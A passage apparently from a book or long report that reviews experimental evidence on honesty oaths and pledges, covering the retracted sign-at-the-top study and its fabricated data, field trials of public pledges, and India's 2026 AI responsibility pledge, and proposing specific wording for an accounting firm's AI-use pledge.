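Zickfeld and colleagues report that the best oath raised compliance by 8.5 percentage points, but the raw averages in the table differ by 7.4 points (89.7% versus 82.3%).

The 8.5-point gain is a statistical model's estimate, while the gain participants actually showed was 7.4 points. Compliance scores range from 0% to 100%, and most are exactly 0% or 100% because people tend to report everything or nothing. Ordinary regression handles such data badly, so the team used an ordered beta regression, which estimates together the chance of a score of 0%, the chance of a score of 100% and the spread of the scores in between. They then used the model to predict average compliance with and without the oath, and took the difference. The method is legitimate, but it assumes that an oath pushes people in the same way along the whole scale, from reporting nothing to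 reporting everything. People may not behave that way, so the prediction can differ from the plain averages.

The overall d of 0.09 also seems to come from the model. Dividing the raw gain of 3.9 points by the spread of individual scores, 30.1 points, gives a d of 0.13, the same as in the seven earlier experiments.

The best of the 21 oaths probably also benefited from some luck, so its effect is likely to be smaller if the test is repeated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for it by pulling every oath's estimate towards the average, which lowered the best oath's effect from d = 0.20 to 0.17 and its modelled gain from 8.5 points to 7.4. The raw gain, by coincidence, was also 7.4 points, and reducing it in the same proportion as the modelled gain would leave about 6.4.

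Many institutions already use a general promise, which a specific one would replace. Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, points out that people filling in a British self-assessment tax return already tick a box to say that their information is honest. Institutions need to know whether specific words work better than general ones, and the evidence on this is less settled. On the study's main measure, none of the 20 variants worked better than the plain oath once the team allowed for making 20 comparisons.

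The results are more encouraging when measured by the share of people who cheated at all, which was 27.5% under the plain oath and 18.5% under the oath that named the report. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that nine-point gap is about 5 to 13 points, and a gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance even among 20 comparisons. But the study was not designed around this measure, so the advantage of specific wording, though probably real, needs to be tested again with the comparison chosen in advance.

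### Why a committee should test its wording

People who write pledges usually choose the version that sounds best to them. Zickfeld and colleagues asked several groups to forecast how much each oath would raise compliance, and none of the groups identified the most effective one. The correlation between forecasts and results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.07 for members of the research team, 0.17 for outside behavioural scientists and 0.18 for laypeople. All three are low enough that they could be due to chance.

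The experts were better at judging how large the effects would be. Team members' forecasts were off by 3.5 points on average, and laypeople's by 8.8. A specialist can warn a committee not to expect too much from a pledge, but may not be able to say which draft to use.

ChatGPT wrote one of the ten successful oaths. It opens with a promise to report income truthfully, then mentions the Red Cross, trust, respect and a just society. Compliance was 87.0%, lower than for the much shorter oath that mentioned only the report. The text combines so many appeals that nobody can tell which of them helped. Length may also discourage people from taking an oath. Only about 2% of participants skipped the oath overall, but refusal rates were higher for the two longest ones.

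### What a game about pennies leaves open

The average participant earned 49p, so reporting nothing would have saved about 17p. People who would not lie for 17p might lie for a thousand pounds, or to finish a report on time. About half of the participants also guessed that the study was about honesty, and some of them may have behaved well for that reason.

Even without an oath, about 69 of every 100 people reported their full income. The best oath raised that to between 81 and 82, and 18 or 19 still cheated. Oaths had more effect on men, probably because men cheated more than women in this game and so had more room to improve.

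Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the successful oaths need testing in other cultures and in real settings. Zickfeld was discussing one such test with a local hospital, to see whether an oath would make people more likely to return borrowed medical equipment. That would be a good test of wording because the oath can easily name the act and the hospital can count the returned items.

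### Rewriting a vague AI pledge

Suppose an accounting firm asks its staff to sign this invented but typical pledge: "I will use AI responsibly. I will respect privacy. I will think critically about what AI tells me. I will be transparent. I will help to build a future in which people can trust AI." An employee could upload a client's tax return to a personal chatbot account that afternoon and still feel she had kept the pledge.

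The rewrite below applies the lessons of the tax game. It is untested.

| Vague clause | Specific clause | An act that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| I will use AI responsibly. | Delete it. | None that everyone would agree on |
| I will respect privacy. | I will not enter a client's name, records or files into any AI tool that is missing from the firm's approved list. | Pasting a tax return into a personal chatbot account |
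| I will think critically about what AI tells me. | Before I send a client a document that AI helped me write, I will open every source it cites and check that the source supports the claim. | Sending a memo that cites a tax ruling the employee never opened |
| I will be transparent. | I will state on the first page which sections AI drafted. | Handing in an AI-drafted section with no statement |
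| I will help to build a future in which people can trust AI. | Delete it. | None that everyone would agree on |

The privacy clause replaces an abstract word with a list that staff can look up. IESE Insight similarly advises defining words such as "honestly" by pointing to existing guidelines. This approach works only if the list exists and is easy to find. The clause about sources follows the pattern of Peer and colleagues' pledge, which named a check that people had to make before claiming a result. If the firm's policy forbids unapproved tools, the privacy clause could begin by saying so, since the oath that stated a rule came second in the tax game.

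The three remaining clauses apply at different times, so the firm should probably separate them. Staff could see the privacy clause when they open a chatbot on a work computer, and the other two when they submit a document for a client. Each promise would then be short and appear close to the act it covers. But staff who see the same sentence every day may stop reading it, and the tax game cannot show how quickly that would happen because each participant took the oath only once.

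Specific wording also leaves gaps. An employee who has promised not to enter client files into an unapproved chatbot might describe the client's affairs in her own words instead, and feel that she has kept the promise. A vague clause at least implies that she shouldn't do this. The tax game offered only one way to cheat, and the oath that worked best named it, so the study could not show whether people switch to acts that a pledge doesn't mention. The firm could keep its full policy in a separate document and use the pledge for the two or three acts that worry it most.

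If lapses were as common as cheating was in the tax game, a randomized trial comparing the old wording with the new would need about 340 people per version, based on the sample-size formula.

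## Choosing when and how people sign

After settling the wording of its AI pledge, the accounting firm must still decide when staff will see it and how they will accept it. Much of the evidence behind earlier advice on timing has been discredited. For most of the 2010s, behavioural scientists confidently recommended putting the promise just before the moment when people could lie.

### Reminders just before temptation

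The advice owes much to the 2008 paper in which Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed self-concept maintenance. If people cheat more when they are not thinking about their own standards, a reminder should help most right before they have a chance to cheat. In the paper's best-known experiment, 229 people searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Before starting, some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the others listed ten books they had read in high school. Half of each group kept their puzzle sheets, so nobody could check the scores they reported. In that half, people who had listed books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 puzzles, and people who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.77. People who handed in their sheets solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

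In another experiment in the paper, students instead signed a statement that the test fell under their university's honor system. They too seemed to stop cheating, although the university had no honor code.

The Ten Commandments result failed in the large replication mentioned earlier, *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018). All 25 laboratories followed a plan that the original researchers had approved. In the 19 that qualified for the main analysis, the confidence interval for the reminder's effect ran from 0.09 fewer claimed puzzles to 0.31 more. The original drop of 1.45 puzzles is far outside that range.

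However, people in the replication cheated little even without a reminder, so there was little for one to prevent. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat reported solving only 0.15 more puzzles than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original experiment. The replication is therefore strong evidence against the original result, but a weaker test of whether a reminder can stop someone who is about to cheat. It did not include the honor statement, which Verschuere and colleagues suggest testing next.

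### Signing at the top of the form

Most forms ask for a signature at the end. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* that this is too late, because someone who has just written down a false number has already found an excuse for it. They pointed out that witnesses in court swear to tell the truth before they testify.

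Shu and colleagues reported three experiments. In the first, 101 people solved puzzles for money and then declared their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. A second laboratory experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. In the third, a US car insurer supposedly sent customers at random a form to sign at either the top or the bottom, asking for the current mileage of their cars. Customers could lower their premiums by underreporting their mileage. In 13,488 completed forms, those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car (10%) than those who signed at the bottom. They took this as a sign of greater honesty.

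Moving a signature box costs almost nothing, and the idea spread quickly. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that tax authorities in the United Kingdom and Guatemala had tested it and that a US federal agency credited it with an extra $1.6 million from government vendors in one quarter. The insurer Lemonade, which had hired Ariely as its chief behavioral officer, asked customers to sign an honesty pledge before making a claim.

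Three researchers who wanted to build on the finding could not reproduce it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments in which 4,559 people, some online and some in person, rolled dice or solved anagrams for money. Signing first made no difference in any of them. The three researchers, one of whom had worked on the 2012 paper, then joined its four other authors to repeat the first tax-form experiment with 1,235 people. This time 56% of the comparison group cheated, so signing first had plenty of room to reduce cheating. Signing at the top still had no significant effect on how many people cheated, how much they overstated, or what travel expenses they claimed.

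These experiments rule out an effect close to the original, which was about one standard deviation on the puzzle task, but they can't rule out a very small one. The combined estimate for the share of people who cheat is compatible with a standardized effect of up to about 0.1 in either direction. A general oath improves honesty by only about 0.13 compared with no oath, so any gain from moving the oath up the page was likely to be smaller than that.

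### How the fabrication showed

Kristal and colleagues also found that the insurer's two groups of customers differed before the experiment began. Cars in the bottom-signing group had an average odometer reading of about 75,000 miles, and cars in the top-signing group about 60,000. With more than 13,000 customers, random assignment should have made these averages almost equal. They suspected that the randomization had failed, and posted the data online.

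Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a much worse problem. In August 2021, they and the three behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada presented the evidence.

The first clue was how far people had driven. In real records, most drivers cover a moderate distance and a few cover very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven farther. For the first car on each policy, 134 customers had driven between 10,000 and 10,500 miles, and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000. Using a spreadsheet to add a random number between 0 and 50,000 to each car's earlier reading would produce this pattern.

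The second clue was the lack of rounding. People who write down a mileage by hand often put 17,500 when the odometer shows 17,498. The earlier readings contained many rounded figures, but in the readings from the experiment, numbers ending in 000 or 00 were no more common than any others.

The third clue was that half of the earlier readings for the first car were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria, 6,744 of each. The Calibri customers had near-identical counterparts in Cambria, whose readings were each higher by less than 1,000 miles. The Cambria figures also lacked round numbers. Someone seems to have doubled the size of the study by copying the Calibri customers' records and adding a small random number to each reading to disguise the copy.

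The 2012 paper's five authors all agreed that the data were fraudulent, and the journal retracted it. No one can tell from the file who fabricated them. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, The Hartford. He denied any part in the fabrication and said the company had sent him the data. The Hartford told BuzzFeed News that it had found a record of a small project with Ariely but no data or results. According to Ariely, an investigation by his employer, Duke University, ended in 2024 without finding evidence that he had knowingly used false data.

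The first laboratory experiment also came under suspicion. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), by Data Colada's Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, points out that a few rows were out of order in the experiment's spreadsheet, which was otherwise sorted by experimental group and then by participant number. Those rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. Excel's hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas suggested that someone had moved several of them by hand from one group to another. Simonsohn and colleagues report that Francesca Gino, then at the University of North Carolina, was the only author involved in collecting and analysing these data.

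Gino denies wrongdoing. Harvard Business School, where she later worked, set up a committee of three professors, which after 18 months found her responsible for research misconduct, according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025). Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge rejected all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university and upheld its power to revoke her tenure, according to Chavez's *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (2026). Gino has since asked him to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán's *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (2026).

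### What the retraction leaves standing

The discredited claim is that signing at the top of a form makes people more honest than signing at the bottom. Whether signing a pledge makes people more honest than signing nothing is a separate question, and Kristal and colleagues say their paper makes no claim about honor codes, oaths or honesty statements in general. The retracted paper's first experiment also reported less cheating among people who signed at the top than among those who signed nothing, but that result can no longer count as evidence. The seven preregistered experiments and the 21-oath study covered earlier don't depend on the retracted paper.

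Mazar, who co-wrote the 2012 and 2020 papers, draws the same distinction in a 2024 statement on Many Co-Authors' *Paper #24*, a page where researchers account for work they published with Gino. She lists several experiments in which people who promised before reporting were more honest than people who promised nothing, and one exam study in which those who promised cheated more. She leaves open why experiments comparing a promise with no promise often find a difference when those comparing signing before with signing after do not.

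Part of the answer may be that people who sign at the end already know, when they start, that they will have to vouch for what they write. On a one-page form, they can see the signature line at the bottom before they write their first number. Shu and colleagues deliberately put everything on one page for this reason. If expecting to sign already restrains people, moving the line adds nothing. An online form that reveals the declaration only on its last screen might work differently, but these experiments do not test that.

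The wording may matter too. In the tax-form experiment and its replication, people declared that they had "carefully examined this return" and that it was correct. Those who signed at the top were vouching for a form they had not yet filled in. A promise to fill it in truthfully would have made more sense there.

### Tests on real forms

Tax authorities and insurers have tried early signatures on people with real money at stake, with mostly disappointing results. In *Do honesty‐nudges really work?*, Martuza, Skard and colleagues (2022) worked with a large Nordic insurer on an experiment with 5,704 customers filing claims online. Some customers signed at the beginning, some saw a message about how other people behave, some saw an appeal to solidarity, and some received a combination. None of these interventions significantly reduced any of the five fraud indicators the researchers measured.

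The only change was that customers who received the nudges wrote longer descriptions of their losses, which could mean they took more care or felt a need to justify themselves. The experiment has a limitation that the laboratory studies avoid, which is that an insurer usually cannot tell which claims are false and has to rely on warning signs. If only a few claims in a hundred are dishonest, even a useful pledge would barely change how often those signs appear.

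In Guatemala, the tax authority added a signature prompt to the pop-up window where taxpayers prove that they are human before opening the online form. All taxpayers also signed at the end of the form, so the trial tested whether a second signature helps, and it found no effect. A trial run by a local authority in the United Kingdom is the closest real-world match to the retracted claim, because it compared the same statement and signature at the top and at the bottom. It found no significant difference. The US form for government vendors had previously required no signature, so its reported success is not evidence about where a signature should go. Kristal and colleagues also could find no proper statistics for that success.

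| What researchers compared | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signing before or after | Six experiments by Kristal and colleagues | No difference |
| Signing before or after | UK local authority | No significant difference |
| Signing twice or only at the end | Guatemalan tax form | No effect |
| Signing twice or only at the end | Nordic insurer (Martuza and colleagues) | No significant effect on signs of fraud |
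| Signing before or not at all | US form for government vendors | Vendors declared more sales, but without statistics to judge the increase |
| Promising before or not at all | Laboratory and online experiments | Usually a small gain in honesty |

An organization whose forms already have a signature at the bottom therefore has no good reason to pay for a redesign to move it. The tests are less informative for an organization that doesn't yet ask for a promise, because the evidence on adding one comes mainly from games with small stakes.

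In the 21-oath study, people were slightly more honest when they took the oath just before reporting their income than when they took it a few minutes earlier. Both oaths came before the report, so this result does not contradict the failure of signing at the top.

### Reading, ticking, typing and copying

What people have to do when they make a pledge may matter more than where the pledge appears on the page. In four preregistered experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, Peer, Mazar, Feldman and Ariely separated involvement, which ranged from just reading the pledge to retyping all of it, from identification, meaning whether people gave their name, initials or an ID number. A pledge can have either feature without the other, since someone can copy out a pledge anonymously or initial one they have not read.

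According to *Honesty Pledges to reduce Unethical Behavior*, the public record of the experiments' data, involvement was often more effective than identification, and pledges with little of either mostly had no effect. The researchers also gave participants several tasks in a row to see how long a pledge's effect lasted. Retyping a pledge had a more lasting effect than reading one, but showing the reading-only pledge again before each task made it more effective and compensated for this difference.

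Two of the four researchers, Mazar and Ariely, also co-wrote the retracted paper. In this case the team registered its plans in advance and posted its data, so outsiders can check the results.

The Center for Advanced Hindsight, Ariely's research centre at Duke, ran related studies for the British tax authority. Its case study *Honesty* describes two online and laboratory-style experiments with 6,816 people, who could win extra raffle entries by exaggerating their results in coin flips, die rolls and puzzles. Before a task, people accepted an honesty statement by ticking a box, signing, typing their name or retyping the statement. Typing a name and retyping the statement each significantly reduced the number of cheaters in both experiments. The case study does not report this for ticking a box or signing.

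In the second experiment, people did three tasks a day for three days and saw up to nine prompts. The number of prompts affected honesty more than their type did, and in five of six tests repetition mattered at least as much as having seen a prompt recently. This fits poorly with the old theory that timing matters most. It also suggests that repeating prompts could be a simple alternative to long declarations, though three days is too short to show whether people eventually stop noticing a prompt that appears every time.

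Retyping the oath made little difference on average in the larger tax game with 21 oaths, so the case for it is not settled. It probably helps in some settings, perhaps because people have to read the words to retype them. The oath in the tax game was a short statement on the screen, and most people may have read it anyway.

### What this means for "I agree" boxes

The usual click-through agreement has nearly every feature that these experiments found to be weak. A new chatbot user can click "I agree" without reading the several thousand words of terms, and may not break any of the rules until months later. The rule against impersonating other people, for example, is one of dozens. The agreement is unlikely to change behaviour much, but it may still be worth having because it gives the company a clear basis for closing rule-breakers' accounts.

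A tick box beside one short, specific sentence can help. Even people who only ticked a box in the tax game were somewhat more honest on average than people who took no oath. The box should start empty, because the Norwegian experiment on active promises found no benefit when "Yes" was already selected.

For the accounting firm, the main drawback of a more demanding pledge is the time it takes. Suppose 200 employees each upload ten files a day to an AI tool, and copying out the privacy promise takes 20 seconds. Retyping it at every upload would take about 11 hours of staff time a day, and employees would soon look for a way to paste the text. The firm could instead have staff retype the promise once a week and tick a one-sentence version at each upload, which would take a few seconds. That combination fits the findings on involvement and repetition, but nobody has tested it on AI use.

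## Making pledges public and running mass campaigns

The accounting firm could also show clients its staff's promises, for example on a signed notice in the meeting room. In the Lyon experiment, a public oath made more advisors fully truthful than a private one did, but the people they advised could sometimes catch a lie. The firm's clients, by contrast, cannot see what an accountant pastes into a chatbot.

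Researchers have tested promises with some kind of audience in clinics, in hotels and before elections. All three experiments recorded what people did instead of asking them about it.

### Signed posters in examination rooms

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, although the drugs do not work against viruses. In *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (2014), Meeker, Knight and colleagues tested whether a public promise would reduce this. They recruited 14 clinicians at five community clinics in Los Angeles and randomly chose seven to hang a large poster in their examination rooms for 12 weeks. Each poster showed the clinician's photograph and signature, explained in English and Spanish why antibiotics often do not help, and included a promise to avoid prescribing them when they were "likely to do more harm than good".

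The researchers then used the clinics' electronic records to count antibiotic prescriptions for conditions that do not call for them.

| | Before the posters | While the posters were up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with a poster | 43.5% | 33.7% | −9.8 points |
| Clinicians without a poster | 42.8% | 52.7% | +9.9 points |

The difference between the two changes is 19.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 33.0. Half of that difference arose because the clinicians without posters prescribed more than before. The posters went up in the cold and flu season, which may have increased prescribing everywhere. With only seven clinicians in each group, a few unusual ones could also have produced much of the rise. The researchers had calculated that they needed 522 visits to detect a ten-point difference reliably, but only 235 of the 954 visits they studied took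 place while the posters were up. The posters probably helped, but their true effect could easily be half the measured difference.

Meeker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians evaded the promise by recording colds as illnesses that justify antibiotics. The effect did not fade over the 12 weeks, but they did not measure what happened after the posters came down.

The poster may have worked partly through the patients. Someone who has just read that antibiotics do not cure viruses may stop asking for them, which makes the doctor's promise easier to keep. Meeker and colleagues point out that the posters would be just as useful to a clinic if so. But it matters to anyone copying the idea elsewhere, because the accounting firm's clients are not pressing its staff to use unapproved chatbots. Information alone is unlikely to explain the effect, since earlier trials of posters without a signed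 promise had weak or negative results.

### Lapel pins for hotel guests

Baca-Motes, Brown and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment with 2,416 hotel guests. Guests who made a brief, specific promise at check-in to be environmentally friendly, and received a lapel pin to mark it, were over 25% more likely, in relative terms, to hang up at least one towel for reuse.

The guests did not know that they were in an experiment or that anyone was recording their towel use, so fear of being caught is unlikely to explain the result. Strangers in the lobby could see the pin but not what its wearer did with the towels. The pin may have worked mainly through its effect on the wearers, by reminding them of the promise or making them feel like people who care about the environment.

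### Pledges to vote

Most of the honesty experiments could not separate the effect of a promise from that of a reminder. *Walking the walk?* (Costa, Schaffner and Prevost, 2018) came close. The researchers worked with an environmental group that was recruiting young voters on college campuses before two 2016 elections, the Pennsylvania primary and the general election in Colorado. Organizers worked in shifts of about four hours. In about 70% of the shifts, chosen at random, they asked people to sign a pledge to vote. In the others, they asked people to sign a card requesting a reminder about the election.

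Both groups later received mail reminding them either to vote or that they had pledged to vote. The researchers then looked up about 12,000 people in official voting records.

In Colorado, 66.2% of pledgers with an address in the state voted, compared with 62.6% of those who signed the other card. In Pennsylvania, many people signed after the registration deadline, too late for the pledge to help. Among those who could still vote, turnout was 39.1% for pledgers and 34.6% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining the two experiments gives a gain of 3.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.4.

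The gain was 5.6 points among people who had never voted before, and close to zero or slightly negative among people who had. Costa and colleagues suggest that new voters do not yet think of themselves as voters or non-voters, so a pledge can still shape how they see themselves. The evidence that the gain differs between the two groups is borderline.

The experiment compared people who signed a pledge card with people who signed a card asking for a reminder, and left out everyone who refused. If reluctant voters had asked for a reminder but refused to pledge, the pledgers would have been keener to vote from the start. This probably did not happen, because pledge shifts made up 69.9% of the shifts in Pennsylvania and produced 71.3% of the signatures.

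### What the three promises had in common

| | Clinicians | Hotel guests | Young voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Not prescribing needless antibiotics | Reusing towels | Voting in one election |
| Reminder | Poster in the room | Pin on the lapel | Card in the mail |
| Audience for the promise | Every patient | Anyone who noticed the pin | The organizer who took the card |
| Could the audience see the act? | Yes, for their own visit | Mostly not | No |
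| Effect | 19.7 points fewer needless prescriptions | Over 25% more guests reused a towel | 3.7 points higher turnout |

Each promise named an act that people could recognise when the time came, and each came with a reminder close to that time. The effect was largest where the audience was in the room watching the decision. That fits the idea that publicity matters most when others can see what people do, but it is only a pattern across three very different experiments. Unlike the Lyon experiment, none of them compared a public promise with the same promise made privately. The voting experiment had the weakest audience and the most careful comparison, so 3.7 points is a sensible guess at what a specific promise adds to a reminder.

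Making the act public may have a larger effect than making the promise public. Costa and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which a message designed to increase social pressure raised voter turnout by up to 6.3 percentage points more than an appeal to civic duty. They note that such messages can cause a backlash, which a pledge avoids.

### Pledges not to use a phone while driving

The US phone company AT&T has run It Can Wait, one of the best-known pledge campaigns about technology. AT&T's *TEXTING & DRIVING* asks everyone to pledge never to text and drive. The pledge covers one specific act, so signers know at once when they have broken it.

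The campaign's own figures show little sign that it changed driving. The share of people in AT&T's tracking survey who admitted to texting while driving was 68% in September 2012 and 69% in June 2013, according to documents published by Digiday. The share who said they had seen no messages about the danger rose from 38% to 40%. In The Dallas Morning News' *AT&T spending millions to get message across* (2013), a company spokeswoman said that 75% of Americans had heard the message, but that "now we have to move the needle on behavior".

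These figures do not prove that the pledge failed, because they describe the whole public, not just the people who signed, and texting at the wheel might have risen faster without the campaign. The later evidence is no better. On its annual pledge day, AT&T (2019) reported that more than eight in ten people still drove distracted, and claimed that research shows pledging and speaking up to friends work. It cited a survey finding that half of people are more likely to stop if a friend or passenger asks them to. That finding concerns a request from someone in the car, who can see the phone, rather than a pledge.

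Some evaluators have watched drivers instead of questioning them. *An Integrative Review on Teen Distracted Driving for Model Program Development* describes a campaign by a hospital and a school. After the campaign, the share of drivers seen texting near the school fell from 13% to 10%. The evaluation had no randomized comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall.

The best test used an insurer's phone app to record when drivers were holding their phones. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving*, Ebert, Xiong and colleagues randomly divided 1,653 US customers into five groups for ten weeks in 2021. Before the trial, these drivers used a handheld phone for about six and a half minutes per hour of driving. All of them could already lower their insurance premium by reducing their handheld use. Each group after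 the first received everything the previous group did, plus something new.

| What the group received | Handheld use compared with the first group |
|---|---|
| Facts about the danger | – |
| Plus a free phone mount | No significant difference |
| Plus a commitment and tips on forming habits | No significant difference |
| Plus weekly goals with points, and a ranking against other drivers | 51 seconds less per hour (14.2%) |
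| Plus prize money | 90 seconds less per hour (24.8%) |

The last two reductions were 20.5% and 27.6% in the published paper, *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Both lasted until monitoring ended, between 25 and 65 days after the programme.

Drivers were told how much they used their phones and asked to commit to cutting that by a set amount each week until they reached one minute per hour. They also wrote down why it would be good if everyone did the same. Of those who answered the question, 98.7% agreed to commit, but that figure doesn't show whether they went on to use their phones less.

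Several things may have weakened the commitment. "Yes!" was already selected on the form, a default that made promises ineffective in the Norwegian experiment. Drivers in the commitment group received tips by text message, but they weren't reminded of their weekly goals or told whether they had met them, and nobody else knew what they had promised. Drivers in the next group received a weekly message about their "pledged goal", and up to nine other drivers saw their phone use on a leaderboard, under their initials. The trial cannot show whether the reminders, the points or the leaderboard made the difference. It could also have missed a small effect of the commitment, since each group had only about 330 people. Still, it gives little reason to expect much from a campaign that only asks people to sign a pledge.

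### The Pro-Truth Pledge

People who sign the Pro-Truth Pledge promise to check information before they share it and to ask others to withdraw claims that turn out to be unreliable. About 6,700 people and organizations had signed by 2018, one of its creators wrote in The Conversation. Social media posts are much easier to observe than phone use in cars, so other people could see whether signers keep this pledge. The Pro-Truth Pledge website describes a signer who shared an article from an unreliable political site and withdrew it after other signers asked him to. His behavior changed, and publicity plainly played a part, but one story cannot show how often this happens.

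The pledge's creators and a colleague from outside the project ran two studies of signers' sharing on Facebook. Patheos' *The Pro-Truth Pledge prompts truthful behavior, according to psychology studies*, a blog post in support of the pledge, presents them as evidence that it works. In one study, 24 signers rated from 1 to 5 how well their sharing matched the pledge before and after they signed. The ratings rose by a statistically significant amount.

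This evidence is weak because the signers gave both ratings after signing, so they had to remember how they used to behave, and they knew which answer would reflect well on the pledge. Teenagers who broke a virginity pledge often forgot having taken it. People who are proud of a pledge may instead remember having been more careless before it than they were. Both studies also looked only at people who had chosen to sign, who may have been growing more careful anyway. Researchers could get better evidence by offering the pledge to a random half of a group of volunteers and counting the links to unreliable sites that each half shares over the next six months.

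### India's AI responsibility pledge

The record-setting Indian campaign of 16 and 17 February 2026 was much larger than any of these studies. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, organized it with the Indian branch of the chipmaker Intel. IANS's *AI Responsibility Pledge campaign on Feb 16 to aim for Guinness World*, published five days before the start, shows that the organizers intended to set the record from the outset. They invited students of all ages, teachers, parents, officials and workers to click a "Take the Pledge" button on a website.

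Participants answered questions about imagined situations involving data privacy, accountability, transparency and misinformation, according to Business Today's *AI Impact Summit* (2026). They received access to AI courses along with their badge. The pledge itself consisted of the four general statements described at the start.

The organizers aimed for 5,000 pledges and received 250,946 valid ones. A Guinness adjudicator confirmed the record at a government summit on AI in New Delhi. The minister for electronics and information technology thanked "the 250,000 students who have taken this pledge", although the campaign was open to everyone. The Press Information Bureau reports that the government was mobilising colleges across the country and encouraging teachers to lead discussions.

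The published results are a count of pledges, and none of these three accounts mentions measuring what signers did with AI before or after pledging. The accounts date from the weeks around the campaign, too early to include a follow-up, but they don't mention plans for one either.

### What the number of signers could mean

Some arithmetic shows why people find large campaigns attractive. In the tax game, the general honesty oath lowered the share of people who cheated by 3.8 percentage points. If the Indian pledge changed conduct by the same amount, the number of signers who acted differently would be

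250,946 × 0.038 ≈ 9,500

The best oath in the game lowered cheating by 12.8 points, which would give

250,946 × 0.128 ≈ 32,000

Neither figure is an estimate of what happened in India. Players in the tax game took the oath minutes before they could cheat, whereas a student who took the Indian pledge in February might not be tempted to misuse AI until May, when a grade is at stake. Also, 31.3% of players who took no oath cheated, but nobody knows how many of the Indian signers would have misused AI without the pledge. If only 2% of signers would ever have done so, that is about 5,000 people, so the pledge could not have changed the conduct of 9,500.

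Even the general oath in the game was more specific than the Indian pledge. The voting pledge produced almost the same gain, 3.7 points, but it covered a single act on a single date and came with a mailed reminder. The true effect of the Indian pledge could be zero.

### The case for mass campaigns and the case against

The best argument for a mass pledge campaign is its reach. Running a website for 250,000 people costs little more than running one for 5,000, so even a tiny effect could be worth having. If one in 200 of 250,000 signers stopped pasting other people's medical details into chatbots, that would be 1,250 people.

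The questions may also have taught people something, for example that a chatbot company might store what they type, which many users have never considered. Any such benefit would come from the questions rather than the pledge, so the organizers could have offered the questions alone. Still, the record attempt and badge probably attracted people who would never have signed up for a lesson on data privacy.

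Supporters can also argue that mass pledges create norms, and it is possible that a student who sees the badge on several classmates' profiles will conclude that careful use of AI is normal. But the badge shows only that its owner completed a pledge, not what the owner now does differently, so classmates have no specific behavior to copy. In the insurance trial, drivers learned that 90% of surveyed customers were interested in using their phones less and committed to doing the same, but their phone use did not change significantly. Popularity may even weaken a pledge, as it seemed to do with virginity pledges.

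The main argument against such campaigns is that they reward signatures rather than changes in behaviour. A record for the most pledges in 24 hours gives organisers a reason to make signing quick and the wording agreeable. A promise such as "I will not submit text that I have not read" would probably attract fewer signatures, because some people would realise that they did not intend to keep it. Recruiting through colleges adds to the problem, since a student who signs because a lecturer asks the whole class to has not made much of a choice. A government that can announce 250,946 pledges may also be less likely to check whether anything changed, and companies can treat their own public promises as a substitute for checking too.

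These objections apply to how campaigns choose their goals, and organizers could address most of them without reaching fewer people. On the present evidence, the Indian campaign got attention, but there is no good reason to think it changed how people behaved.

### How the campaign could have tested itself

The organizers had a quarter of a million willing participants on one website, which most researchers lack. They could have added a specific promise to the pledge, such as "I will remove names and identity numbers before I paste a document into a chatbot." The website could then have randomly assigned some visitors to three groups.

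| Group | On the day | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Answers the scenario questions, and can take the pledge after the follow-up | Conduct without a promise |
| Private pledge | Answers the questions and takes the pledge, but gets the badge after the follow-up | What the promise adds to the lesson |
| Public pledge | Answers the questions, takes the pledge and gets a badge that displays the promise | What publicity adds to the promise |

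A month later, the website would invite all three groups to a short exercise in one of its courses. Each person would receive an invented patient's file and use a chatbot on the site to draft a letter from it. The site would record whether they removed the patient's name and identity number before pasting the file. This would put no real patient's data at risk and would not rely on people reporting their own behaviour.

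If about 31% of people would otherwise leave the name in, the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 2,260 people per group to detect a fall of 3.8 points. Many would ignore the invitation, and if one in five completed the exercise, each group would need about 11,300 people, or 33,900 in all. The record attempt would lose only the questions-only group and would still have collected about 239,600 pledges. The extra work would be some programming and a round of messages.

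The organizers would have to check that similar shares of each group completed the exercise. If the pledge made careless people more likely to skip the exercise, the results would overstate the pledge's effect. Friends in different groups might also talk, which would shrink the differences between the groups. And people may take more care in an exercise on a government website than at work under deadline, so a good result would still need a second test in an ordinary office or classroom.

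## Student honor codes with and without supervision

Some American colleges have relied on honor pledges during exams for more than a century. Princeton introduced its honor code in 1893. Students took exams with no teacher watching and signed a pledge on each one. They also had to report any classmate they saw cheating, and a committee of students judged the accused.

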